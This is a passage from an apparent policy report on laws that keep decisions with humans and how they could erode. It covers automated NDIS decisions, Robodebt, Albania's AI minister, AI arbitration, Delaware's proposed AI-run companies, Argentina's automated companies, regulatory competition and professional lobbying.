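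Other parts of the law restore some limits. Where a decision needs judgment, the chief executive must publish a decision tree that lists circumstances a computer can identify objectively and the outcome for each. The program could, for example, approve a cheap wheelchair accessory that appears on an approved list and fits the applicant's existing plan. It must refer any case the tree doesn't cover to a person. An AI system that made its own judgment about each applicant would not fit this model. But these limits are also statutory, so a later parliament could repeal them.

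In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) of the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute objected to the bill before it passed. They knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly allowed automating discretionary decisions, and they accepted such automation only where the result clearly benefits the person affected. The memorandum does not keep to that limit, since its decision trees can end in "no" as well as "yes". Brennan and colleagues also objected that the minister could extend automation to any other provision of the scheme's main act. Parliament can veto an extension, but the extension doesn't need its approval.

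Their criticism of the power to correct mistakes is especially persuasive. Only the chief executive may use this power to replace a computer's decision with a better one, and the chief executive may not delegate it. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). If 1% of them asked for a correction each year, the chief executive would receive about 31 requests every working day. Participants keep their ordinary rights of review, but reviews take time and do not cover every action.

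The bill's main purpose was to slow the growth of spending, by a projected A$37.8 billion over four years. Most of that reduction comes from tighter eligibility and lower funding rather than automation, but an agency under pressure to limit spending has a strong reason to use its new power. That power took effect seven days after the law was signed, according to People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026). The government did agree to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least a week before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

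An agency can also keep a person in the process while removing their judgment from the decision. Brennan and colleagues report that since 2024, staff assessing older Australians for home care have conducted the interviews but used a tool whose result they cannot change, even if it seems wrong.

### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used a disastrous automated program, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The program divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly over 26 fortnights. But the law based each fortnight's payment on what the person earned in that fortnight.

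Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and received benefits of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Averaging their earnings over the year would put their income at A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the program would calculate that they should have received only A$50 a fortnight. It would demand A$5,850 back from a person who owed nothing, unless they could prove their real earnings, often with payslips from years before.

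Officials had checked about 20,000 suspicious cases a year, and the automated system sent that many letters in a week. Staff time had limited how many people a bad method could harm, and automation removed that limit.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It repaid the money, added A$112 million in compensation and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

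A deeming clause settles only who made a decision, so it could not make Robodebt's decisions lawful. A human signature would not have made them lawful either, because the method contradicted the statute. People had designed the scheme and kept it going, even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. The program did simple arithmetic and was far from modern AI.

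The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with clear rights of review and public access to the rules that programs follow. Australia still does not have one, but in July 2026 the government gave the attorney-general the task of developing it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Two months later Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own version, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, which would require human oversight across the federal government.

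### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI "minister" called Diella and put it in charge of public procurement. The Tirana Times (2025) reported that he promised government contracts would be "100 percent free from corruption".

Diella is not legally a minister. The German broadcaster DW did not find it among the 16 cabinet members whom the president appointed by decree on 15 September. The decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". DW reads Albania's constitution as requiring every minister to be a natural person. A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) says that no Albanian law provides for an AI minister.

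Rama is therefore answerable for Diella, but the quoted words do not give its output legal force, as an Australian deeming clause would. The actor Anila Bisha sued the government, alleging that Diella used her face and voice without permission (Shehu 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

Rama would probably have to amend the constitution to make Diella a real minister. An amendment requires 94 of the 140 votes in parliament, and his party won 83 seats in 2025. But he could follow Diella's advice on every contract without an amendment, just as the Hong Kong fund's directors could defer to VITAL without making it a legal director.

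### Judges and arbitrators

Constitutions protect judges more clearly than they protect most other officials. Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to judges, Australia's makes federal judges retire at 70, and the US constitution lets federal judges serve "during good Behaviour". The drafters of these provisions plainly assumed that judges would be human.

Most rules on how judges may use AI are only guidance. Judges in England and Wales may use it for tasks such as summarizing documents, but remain personally responsible for anything issued in their name. Interim guidance for American federal courts, from July 2025, warns against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. That month, two federal judges withdrew orders containing serious errors, and both later said their staff had used AI to draft the orders. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that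 AI may assist judges but must not decide in their place, however advanced it becomes.

In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court used reasoning similar to that in *Pintarich*. A judge had quoted ChatGPT in a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs. The court let the ruling stand, partly because the judge had reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot. That order of events will be difficult to establish in other cases, especially if judges start with an AI draft.

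Parties to a commercial dispute can also hire a private arbitrator instead of going to public court, and courts will normally enforce the arbitrator's award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no witnesses. Both sides must agree to use it. The system analyses the documents and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, edits if necessary and signs.

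A human signature on an arbitration award reduces the risk that a court will refuse to enforce it. American law lets courts set aside an award if the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties granted. In April 2025 a consumer, John LaPaglia, relied on this rule to challenge an award in favour of Valve, a video game company. He alleged that the arbitrator had handed part of the decision to AI, although the parties had agreed to a human. His argument would be much weaker against an award from an AI system that both sides had chosen.

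French law requires a human arbitrator in domestic cases, but the US Federal Arbitration Act does not expressly require one. In the United States, a large company could therefore try to write AI arbitration into its standard contracts. If courts enforced those terms, the company's customers would lose access to a human judge without any change to the Constitution.

### How easily each reservation can go

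| Reservation | Where it comes from | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| US officers need a valid appointment | Constitution | An amendment approved by two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states |
| US contractors may not perform inherently governmental functions | Statute and procurement rules | An ordinary act of Congress |
| German agencies may not fully automate discretion | Statute | An ordinary act, for all agencies or one field |
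| An Australian decision needs a mental process | Court rulings | A deeming clause |
| Albanian ministers must be human | Constitution, on DW's reading | Two-thirds of parliament |
| Judges must be human | Constitutions in the United States, Germany and Australia | A constitutional amendment |
| Judges should not let AI decide for them | Partly constitutional, but mostly guidance and practice | New guidance, or a gradual change of habit |
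| Arbitrators must be human | Statute in France, the parties' agreement in the United States | A new statute in France, a new contract in the United States |

The constitutional rules are the hardest to repeal, but they mainly protect an office and its holder's authority to make the final decision. A judge or minister can satisfy most of them by signing what an AI system wrote. Judges could interpret their constitutions more strictly and demand evidence that the official actually considered the case. American courts would then have to examine how officials reached their decisions, which the Supreme Court discouraged in 1941.

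## Competition between jurisdictions to host AI-run companies

A state can lose the benefit of a strict law if companies can choose to follow another state's law. Regulatory competition occurs when jurisdictions change their rules to attract firms, fees or investment. Delaware and Argentina are considering laws to attract AI-run companies. How much such laws could weaken barriers elsewhere depends on which legal obligations stop applying to a company when it moves.

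### What a company can choose

Under the internal-affairs rule, American courts settle disputes among a company, its directors and its owners by the law of the state where the company is registered. The owner of a bakery in Ohio can register it in Delaware without moving the business. Delaware law then determines who may direct the company, what duties they owe and, usually, whether the owner must pay its debts.

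Most other obligations depend on where the company works or whom it serves. The bakery must still follow Ohio's food safety rules. A doctor who treats patients by video generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is, and European data protection law covers American companies that offer services to people in Europe. A company can therefore avoid a human-director rule by registering elsewhere, but to avoid a licensing law it must stop serving the customers that law protects.

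Goods are different because customs officers don't check whether humans or AI managed the factory. Suppose a country requires human managers and its furniture makers spend $100 to make a chair, while an AI-run factory abroad spends $60 plus $5 for shipping. The country would need a tariff of at least $35 per chair to protect its own firms. Without a tariff, the rule only stops them from matching the foreign factory's costs. Local rules can therefore protect human-run clinics and law firms much better than human-run manufacturers.

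### How Delaware's AI companies would work

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create a new kind of business called an artificial intelligence company (AIC). According to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), several states already recognize businesses governed through blockchain software, but Delaware's proposal stands out because it would specifically allow AI agents to be managers.

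An AI agent would run the AIC "without routine human supervision or intervention" and would have to keep a signed record of every action. If the AIC lost its agent, its owner would have to appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. After 30 days without an agent, a court could dissolve the company, even if a human was still running it. Delaware's existing law, by contrast, requires a human on every corporation's board.

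Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called the member. During the test, the member would have to be a Delaware company or similar entity, and one AIC could not own another. The member could take the profits and dissolve the AIC at any time, so the bill doesn't create the ownerless company that Bayern described. The member would owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but only the member could sue in the AIC's name, so enforcing those duties would require the member to sue itself unless a receiver or bankruptcy trustee took over.

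The bill also requires an AIC to be "adequately capitalized". The company must have enough capital for its type of business and be able to pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount set by Delaware's Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. If the minimum were $250,000, an AIC with liabilities of $400,000 would need more than $650,000 in assets.

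If that $250,000 cost 5% a year, the AIC would spend $12,500 a year on it, or $1.25 per unit on sales of 10,000 units. The annual tax of $1,000 would add 10 cents per unit. The total of $1.35 is far smaller than the $40 gap between the human-run and AI-run firms in the survival example.

### A liability shield that may leak

If the AIC was adequately capitalized when it caused harm, the member would not have to pay merely because it used the AIC as its instrument or agent. The shield has two exceptions:

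- The member used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. The bill counts a violation as willful even if the person only should have known that the law prohibited the conduct.
- The member let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

The member would also remain liable for its own conduct, so an injured person could argue that the member had carelessly chosen or configured the AI.

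Suppose an AIC with $700,000 in assets and $400,000 in debts causes a $10 million accident. If its capital was adequate for its ordinary business, the liability shield would apply and the victims might recover only a small part of their losses. The capital test would then do little to solve the judgment-proof problem.

But another clause requires the member to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and lets the AIC's creditors enforce this. After the accident the AIC would owe $10.4 million. Read literally, the clause would make the member contribute almost $10 million to restore the required capital, so the shield would give the member little protection. A court might avoid this result by deciding that the obligation ends when the AIC stops trading. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC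 would protect its owners as intended, and the conflict between these clauses gives some reason for that doubt.

The bill is stricter about what the AI knows and intends. Fraud claims usually require proof of the defendant's state of mind, which is hard to establish for software. The bill would presume that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or could derive from its "structure, abilities, and training", and that the agent intended its actions and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. If an AIC sold a used machine as new although its records showed the machine's age, the buyer would not have to prove that the AI meant to deceive.

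These presumptions could be very broad, since a model trained on much of the internet can derive an enormous number of facts. The law firm Fasken considers their practical effect uncertain (*AI In The Boardroom E5*, 2026). Human-run companies face no such general presumption, so an AIC might lose some lawsuits that a human-run rival would win.

### Limits on what an AIC may do

An AIC could carry on any lawful business except banking. Spotlight Delaware asked the bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He chuckled and said "fair enough", but he didn't believe a company would do this in practice.

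During the test, AICs could deal only with companies, public agencies and other organizations. A shop like Luna's would not qualify because it sells to individuals. This limit keeps consumers out of the test but doesn't prevent harm to bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by an AIC's delivery van.

Applicants could ask a committee to exempt them from particular Delaware rules, including licensing requirements. The committee would have to consult the agency that enforces each rule and could not grant an exemption the agency refused. The state's medical licensing authority could therefore keep AICs out of medicine. But this veto would protect a profession only as long as the officials in charge of its licence sided with it. Utah's officials did not side with the physicians who objected to Doctronic's waiver.

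Delaware could not waive another state's licences, but the committee could sign agreements with other states or foreign countries to let AICs operate there and to admit companies from their programmes in return. An exemption granted in Delaware could then also apply in the jurisdictions that signed.

The programme would last 30 months, and each company would have up to 24 months to complete its test. The act would expire three years after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Officials could shut down an AIC earlier, and the AIC could not appeal the committee's decision in court.

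Other descriptions of the plan include safeguards that the June draft lacks. Fasken describes limits encoded in the AI, which the AI must check before acting. According to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, State Representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee that worked on the bill, said a lawyer would review each AIC's logs. The draft requires the logs and lets state officials inspect them, but mentions neither encoded limits nor review by a lawyer. Officials could add both by regulation.

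Many businesses would have little reason to become an AIC. An ordinary Delaware LLC can already let an AI system make its decisions, with no minimum capital and no ban on selling to the public. It also shields its owners from liability, though courts sometimes disregard that shield. An AIC would offer more legal certainty and the chance of a licence exemption. In WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem". His criticism seems right for a software business that needs no licence, but less so for a company that wants to do licensed work.

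### Delaware's reasons and its critics

Taxes and fees from companies registered in Delaware bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission that a new type of company, the AIC, would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reports. At $1,000 each, 20,000 AICs would add 1% to that $2 billion. Delaware's larger financial motive may be to keep the companies it already has. Texas and Nevada have changed their laws to attract such companies, and Tesla moved its registration to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package.

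The Secretary of State would also have great power over the test. She would chair the committee and appoint two of its ten voting members, while the governor would appoint four. She would set the minimum capital the new companies must hold to cover the harm they cause, even though she wants them to bring in revenue.

Delaware's Secretary of State and John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) that the United States cannot prevent autonomous commerce. They expect it to move offshore and onto anonymous systems beyond the reach of any court if it has no lawful home in the country. This argument has some force for purely online businesses but is weaker for a clinic or building firm, which must operate where its customers are.

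Their article describes a "public-private partnership led by Norm Ai" to develop the framework for participating companies. Delaware paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September 2026, Delaware Public Media reports. Nay is not on the subcommittee behind the draft, and Griffith described its work as separate from the Secretary of State's. Patibanda-Sanchez declined to answer WHYY's questions about the relationship with Norm Ai. The bill would also exempt records that companies submit to the programme from Delaware's freedom of information law, which could make it hard for outsiders to judge how well the test went.

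Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that the state has no overall plan for dealing with the harm that AI-governed companies could cause. State Representative Frank Burns expects the liability shield to encourage companies to use riskier AI models. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, replied that a state that leads in company registration "would be irresponsible to ignore this".

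In late October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware Governor Matt Meyer to demand documents about the proposal by 9 November. He feared that the bill would protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions. He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use the rules to keep out competitors. Meyer questioned why a Kentucky congressman had written five days before an election and said that he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. The state does not appear to have published a fuller answer.

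The bill was still a draft in November 2026. Griffith said that the wider AI Commission had questions about it and had not yet sent it to the governor or legislature. Legislators are expected to consider it in the session that begins in January 2027. Because it imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each chamber would have to approve it.

### Argentina's "automated companies"

In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced in the *Financial Times* that his government would create "non-human corporations" run by AI. The bill, however, would require a human administrator to oversee an "automated company", according to a July Reuters report carried by CNA. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results.

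There is some disagreement about how much the original text allowed. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the text let AI agents replace humans on a company's board, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. The text defines an automated company as one that needs no employees for its ordinary operation, but this definition does not specify who may direct the company.

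Article 14 made the company liable for harm with its own assets and did not mention anyone else. The government needed votes from senators who objected, and El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* reports that the ruling party agreed to require each automated company to have identifiable humans responsible for it. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the party in the Senate, announced the change in August.

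The change may not satisfy the bill's opponents. Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas* reports that a judge and a prosecutor told senators that charges cannot be brought without an identifiable human. Argentina's main industrial association wants automated companies removed from the bill. Its members include many established firms that could face these new competitors, but its stated objection is legal uncertainty. El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* reports that officials from two provinces complained at a committee hearing that the wider reform would take over provincial powers. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the reform, praised it at the same hearing.

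The bill was still before the Senate in early October 2026. The government openly wants automated companies to register in Argentina, though its spokesperson's office told Reuters that no company had yet committed to invest. One Argentine lawyer had received more than a dozen inquiries. Lan Xuezhao, an investor in AI startups, doubted that the law alone would make Argentina an AI hub, since companies care more about computing power, energy and skilled people. A company could register in Argentina without moving any of these there, but then the country would gain little beyond fees.

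### Whom could a court punish?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei that companies need humans in charge so that there is someone to jail for a company's crimes. Milei answered that courts already punish companies without jailing them, by fining them, seizing their assets or dissolving them. A column in Mint about the exchange sides with Harari, arguing that a fine deters a company because the people who work for it or own it feel the loss, whereas an AI system feels nothing.

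Milei is right that a fine can work without a human manager. If the owner of an AI-run company has invested $5 million in it, a $2 million fine gives that owner a strong reason to correct or replace the AI. But the threat weakens if the company has too few assets within a court's reach to pay, and it disappears if the company has no owner. Harari's point about prison is strongest in these cases.

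Human managers sometimes escape punishment too. The Mint column mentions that Parliament investigated Robert Clive and impeached Warren Hastings for their conduct in India while working for the British East India Company. However, the Commons ended its inquiry into Clive by praising his services, and the Lords acquitted Hastings.

A human administrator of the kind Argentina proposes would give prosecutors someone to charge. But if that person supervises an AI system making thousands of decisions a day, a court would have to decide whether they could reasonably have prevented the crime. An administrator without real control might become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for what the system did.

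### Do company charters race to the bottom?

Long before AI, people predicted that jurisdictions would keep loosening their rules to attract companies. In the 1890s New Jersey attracted many of America's largest companies with permissive laws. After it tightened them in 1913, under Governor Woodrow Wilson, companies moved to Delaware.

In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), William Cary, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, described this process as a "race for the bottom". He thought Delaware had an incentive to favour managers over shareholders because managers choose where to register a company. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

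Ralph Winter disagreed in 1977, arguing that if Delaware's law let managers exploit shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it harder to raise money and would be easier for a rival to take over, so managers had reason to choose laws that investors liked. Roberta Romano's *Law as a Product* (1985) supported this view with evidence that share prices tended to rise when companies announced plans to reincorporate in another state. But companies often reincorporate just before a merger or another major change, which could also explain the rise.

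Later studies have not settled the dispute. Robert Daines (2001) found that Delaware companies were worth about 5% more than similar companies registered elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that the advantage had disappeared after 1996 and had never applied to larger firms. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen (2003) found that states with laws protecting managers from takeovers kept more of their companies, which fits Cary's theory better. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar (2002) argued that most states hardly compete for public companies, because they would gain little revenue from them.

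Europe provides clearer evidence that companies avoid capital requirements. A Danish couple registered their company in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement, and in the *Centros* case of 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark still had to let the company open a Danish branch. Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner (2008) found that people from other EU countries set up more than 67,000 private companies in Britain between 2003 and 2006. Germany responded in 2008 by creating a type of company that needs only one euro of capital. If one state set a strict capital test for AICs and another offered a similar company without one, founders could likewise avoid the test and the first state could come under pressure to relax it.

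Even if Winter was right, his argument applies only to investors, who can refuse to buy shares in a company if they distrust its AI manager. Pedestrians can't negotiate with the owner of a van before it hits them, and human-run competitors can't influence where an AI-run rival registers. Delaware would collect the fees from a permanent AIC law, but most of the people harmed would probably live elsewhere.

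Congress can limit this competition because it can replace state company law. Burns told Delaware Public Media that federal control of company law could destroy Delaware's business of registering companies, and Comer's letter reminded the state of that risk. The law professor Martin Petrin, quoted in *Aucun humain aux commandes*, argues that a federal framework would stop states from outbidding one another.

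### Credit cards after *Marquette*

In consumer lending, a company's home state can determine which law protects its customers in other states. In *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha* (1978), a Nebraska bank charged cardholders in Minnesota up to 18% interest, although Minnesota's limit was 12%. The US Supreme Court ruled that a federal banking law allows a national bank to charge customers in other states the rate permitted in the bank's home state.

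South Dakota removed its interest limits in 1980, and Citibank moved its credit card business there the next year. Delaware passed a similar law in 1981 and also attracted large card issuers. Minnesota could keep its limit but could no longer apply it to banks from those states. Many other states relaxed their limits so local banks could compete.

Competition between banks did not quickly bring prices down. Lawrence Ausubel (1991) found that credit card interest rates stayed at about 18% through most of the 1980s, while the banks' own borrowing costs fell. Congress restricted some card fees and rate increases in 2009, and Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2015) estimated that these limits saved borrowers $11.9 billion a year without making credit harder to get. But cards became available to more people after *Marquette*, so some customers probably gained from the loss of state limits.

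More than 40 US states and territories belong to an agreement that lets nurses licensed in one member state work in the others. If states made a similar agreement for AI systems, a company could get its licence from the most permissive member and use it in all of them. A federal law could make one state's licence valid nationwide without the other states' consent.

### Ships that choose their flag

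Shipowners can register their ships in a foreign country and follow much of its law on taxes, crews and working conditions. This lets them avoid the high wages of American or European crews. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, although owners elsewhere control most of those ships.

Safety standards have not collapsed in the same way, partly because ports can inspect foreign ships. In 1982 European countries agreed to coordinate these inspections, and they now publish a ranking of flags based on how often inspectors detain their ships. Ships under badly ranked flags face more inspections, so a registry that ignores safety can lose customers. Annual losses of large ships have fallen from more than 200 in the early 1990s to fewer than 50 in recent years, though better technology also contributed.

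The United States treats domestic routes differently. Under the Jones Act of 1920, ships that carry goods between American ports must be American-built, American-owned and mostly crewed by Americans. A shipowner can't avoid the law by registering the ship in another country. Fewer than 200 large merchant ships still fly the American flag, and about half of them sail on these protected routes. Many of the rest depend on subsidies or on cargo that the government reserves for them.

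The Jones Act has not fully protected American crews, however. The number of large ships that qualify under it fell from about 250 in 1980 to about 90, as customers turned to trucks, trains and pipelines. A licensed profession could lose customers to unlicensed substitutes in the same way.

### Which barriers can a company escape?

| Barrier | Whose law usually applies | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
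| Human-director rules and fiduciary duties | Place of registration | Company charters |
| Owners' protection from a company's debts | Place of registration | Company charters, with more harm to outsiders |
| Occupational licences | Where the customer is | Jones Act, or credit cards if one state's licence became valid everywhere |
| Certificates of need and taxi permits | Where the facility or taxi operates | Jones Act |
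| Liability for injuries | Usually where the injury happens | Port inspections |
| Human-decision mandates | Usually where the affected person lives or works | Port inspections |
| Decisions reserved to public officials | The government's own law | None, because a citizen cannot register with another tax office |

Registering in Delaware or Argentina would remove few of the barriers that matter most to an AI-run clinic or law firm. The easiest barrier to escape is a rule requiring human directors, and companies could already satisfy it at little cost.

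A state may have the legal right to regulate an online service but lack the power to enforce its rules. It can inspect a clinic within its borders, but the company behind a foreign chatbot that gives medical or legal advice may have no staff, office or bank account there. The state could order app stores and payment companies to cut the service off, much as ports turn away unsafe ships. This would work better against a paid service that needs those companies than against free software that people can run on their own computers.

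## Lobbying: who defends the barriers and who attacks them

A state legislature can repeal a licensing law that a clinic couldn't escape by registering in Delaware, so how long the barriers last depends partly on who lobbies for and against them. Professions have often won such contests against their customers, but AI companies may be stronger opponents.

### Why small groups often win

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He reasoned that an industry would rather have limits on new competitors than a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. An industry also wants the government to hold back substitutes, as butter producers wanted it to do with margarine. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks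 in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. States where many farmers owned trucks tended to allow heavier ones, as did states where railways mostly carried goods too far for trucks to compete.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why customers seldom prevent this. Suppose that each year a licensing rule raises the income of 10,000 professionals by $8,000 each and costs 5 million customers $20 each. The customers lose $100 million and the professionals gain $80 million. But few customers would spend a day at a public hearing to save $20, while many professionals would go to protect $8,000.

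Professionals are also tempted to leave the lobbying to others, since those who pay nothing towards it still get the $8,000. Olson observed that successful associations overcome this by offering their members something extra. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with its journals and its help in malpractice cases. Many American states instead require lawyers to join the state bar.

An AI company has no such difficulty. If repealing the rule would earn one company $50 million a year, it has good reason to lobby even if nobody helps. The gain from repeal also grows as the technology improves. In the survival example, the human-run firm's unit cost is 100 and the AI-run rival's is 60, so removing the barrier is worth up to 40 per unit to the rival and its customers, or up to 80 if the rival's cost falls to 20. Gary Becker argued in 1983 that the more waste a policy causes, the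 harder the people it harms will fight it. If he was right, a licence becomes harder to defend as AI-run firms' costs fall, even if the profession lobbies as hard as ever.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Professions often have allies who do not share their financial interest. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers because legal sellers had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a rule that also enriched the bootleggers.

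An organization can defend a barrier out of both self-interest and sincere concern. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported the state's ban on AI therapy. Its members gain from the ban, but they also had sincere reasons to worry about the responses vulnerable people were getting from chatbots.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI companies in 2023. He cast people who fear AI as the Baptists, and executives who want regulation to keep out smaller competitors as the bootleggers. A rule that benefits bootleggers can still be a good rule. Andreessen has an interest in this argument too, because he invests in AI startups.

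Professions' alliances with safety advocates may not last if AI becomes safer than the people it replaces. An advocate who opposes AI prescriptions because they might injure patients would have reason to support them if trials showed fewer injuries. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, for example, has supported driverless cars. Professions would then have to defend their licences on other grounds, such as jobs or dignity.

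### When owners stop defending the licence

A profession can also split. Suppose an owner employs four professionals at $150,000 each. The practice earns $1 million a year and has $200,000 in other costs, which leaves the owner $200,000. If the law let one professional approve the work of an AI system costing $50,000, the owner could dismiss the other three:

| | Revenue | Total costs | Owner's profit |
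|---|---|---|---|
| Four professionals | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| One professional and AI, same prices | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| One professional and AI, prices 30% lower | $700,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| One professional and AI, prices 50% lower | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |

If the number of customers stays the same, the owner gains from the change as long as competition lowers prices by less than 40%. The three dismissed professionals lose in every case. The owner would still oppose a full repeal of the licence, because repeal would admit rivals that employ no professionals. The owner does best under a rule that keeps the licence but lets each professional approve as much AI work as possible.

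Professions will therefore probably defend their licences firmly while most members work for themselves or expect to, and divide once most are employees. American medicine is well into the shift away from self-employment. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of physicians working in practices wholly owned by physicians fell from 60% in 2012 to 42% in 2024. Pharmacy is an early example of the split. Chain drugstores have lobbied states to raise or abolish limits on how many technicians one pharmacist may supervise, and some pharmacists' groups have resisted.

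### Guilds and new machines

Guilds were associations of merchants or craftsmen that controlled who could practise a trade in most European towns. In *The European Guilds* (2019), the historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues that they survived for centuries because they served both their members and the authorities. Rulers and town councils granted guilds a legal monopoly and helped enforce it. In return, guilds gave them fees, taxes, loans and political support. Stigler's theory describes a similar exchange between industries and legislators.

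Guilds sometimes used this power to stop labour-saving machines. In 1412, Cologne's council refused to let Walter Kesinger build a wheel for twisting silk because it would have taken work from people who did the job by hand.

The ribbon loom, which let one worker weave several ribbons at once, shows how such a ban could fail. Ribbon makers in Leiden rioted against it in the 1620s, and the authorities restricted its use. The Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685, and a later emperor, Charles VI, renewed the ban in 1719. Hamburg's senate had a loom burned in public. But Basel was no longer under the emperor's rule. A merchant named Emanuel Hoffmann had brought a ribbon loom there from the Netherlands in the 1660s, and the city's council sided with the merchants against the guild. Basel became one of Europe's main producers of silk ribbons. Saxony did not allow the loom until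 1765.

An English law of 1551 banned gig mills, machines that raised the surface of woollen cloth before workers trimmed it, but the ban was poorly enforced. By the eighteenth century many clothiers in Gloucestershire used the machines openly. When cloth workers tried to have the law enforced in 1802, the manufacturers appealed to Parliament, which suspended it in 1803 and repealed it in 1809.

S. R. Epstein, another historian, viewed guilds more favorably. He argued in 1998 that they spread technical skills by organizing apprenticeships, and that they mainly resisted machines that replaced skill, not new techniques in general. Ogilvie replies that apprentices also learned trades where guilds were weak or absent. Both historians would expect a guild to resist AI, since it replaces skilled work, so their disagreement matters less for competition from AI.

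### Car dealers and Tesla

American car dealers are a modern case with well-documented results. From the 1930s, and especially in the 1950s, states passed laws to protect dealers from manufacturers that forced unwanted cars on them or opened competing dealerships. Many of these laws bar manufacturers from selling directly to the public. Francine Lafontaine and Fiona Scott Morton (2010) attributed the dealers' influence partly to their importance to state budgets, since they generate about a fifth of sales tax revenue. Almost every legislator also has dealers in their district.

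Tesla, the electric car maker, had no dealers and wanted to run its own shops. Dealers' associations fought it in many states, with mixed results:

- In Massachusetts, the state's highest court ruled in 2014 that dealers could not sue Tesla, because the law protected them only from manufacturers whose cars they sold.
- New Jersey's regulators stopped Tesla's sales in March 2014. A year later, a new law let it open up to four shops.
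- Washington State exempted Tesla in 2014 but closed the same route to later newcomers.
- Michigan tightened its ban in October 2014. Tesla sued, and under a settlement in 2020 residents could buy its cars if the legal transfer took place in another state.
- Texas has kept its ban, although Tesla moved its headquarters there in 2021 and now builds cars there. Texans order them online.

In New Mexico, Tesla opened a shop on tribal land in 2021 because the state's ban did not apply there.

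The laws restricting direct sales inconvenienced Tesla, but it still became the country's largest seller of electric cars. They have hindered Ford and General Motors more, because these companies have thousands of dealers who can invoke the laws if their supplier tries to sell directly. A rule meant to protect one kind of business can therefore delay established firms' response to a newcomer that finds a way around the rule. Listed companies that want to adopt AI managers face a similar problem under fiduciary law.

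### What made barriers last

Four circumstances explain much of why some barriers lasted for generations and others soon became useless, though there are too few cases to tell how much each one matters.

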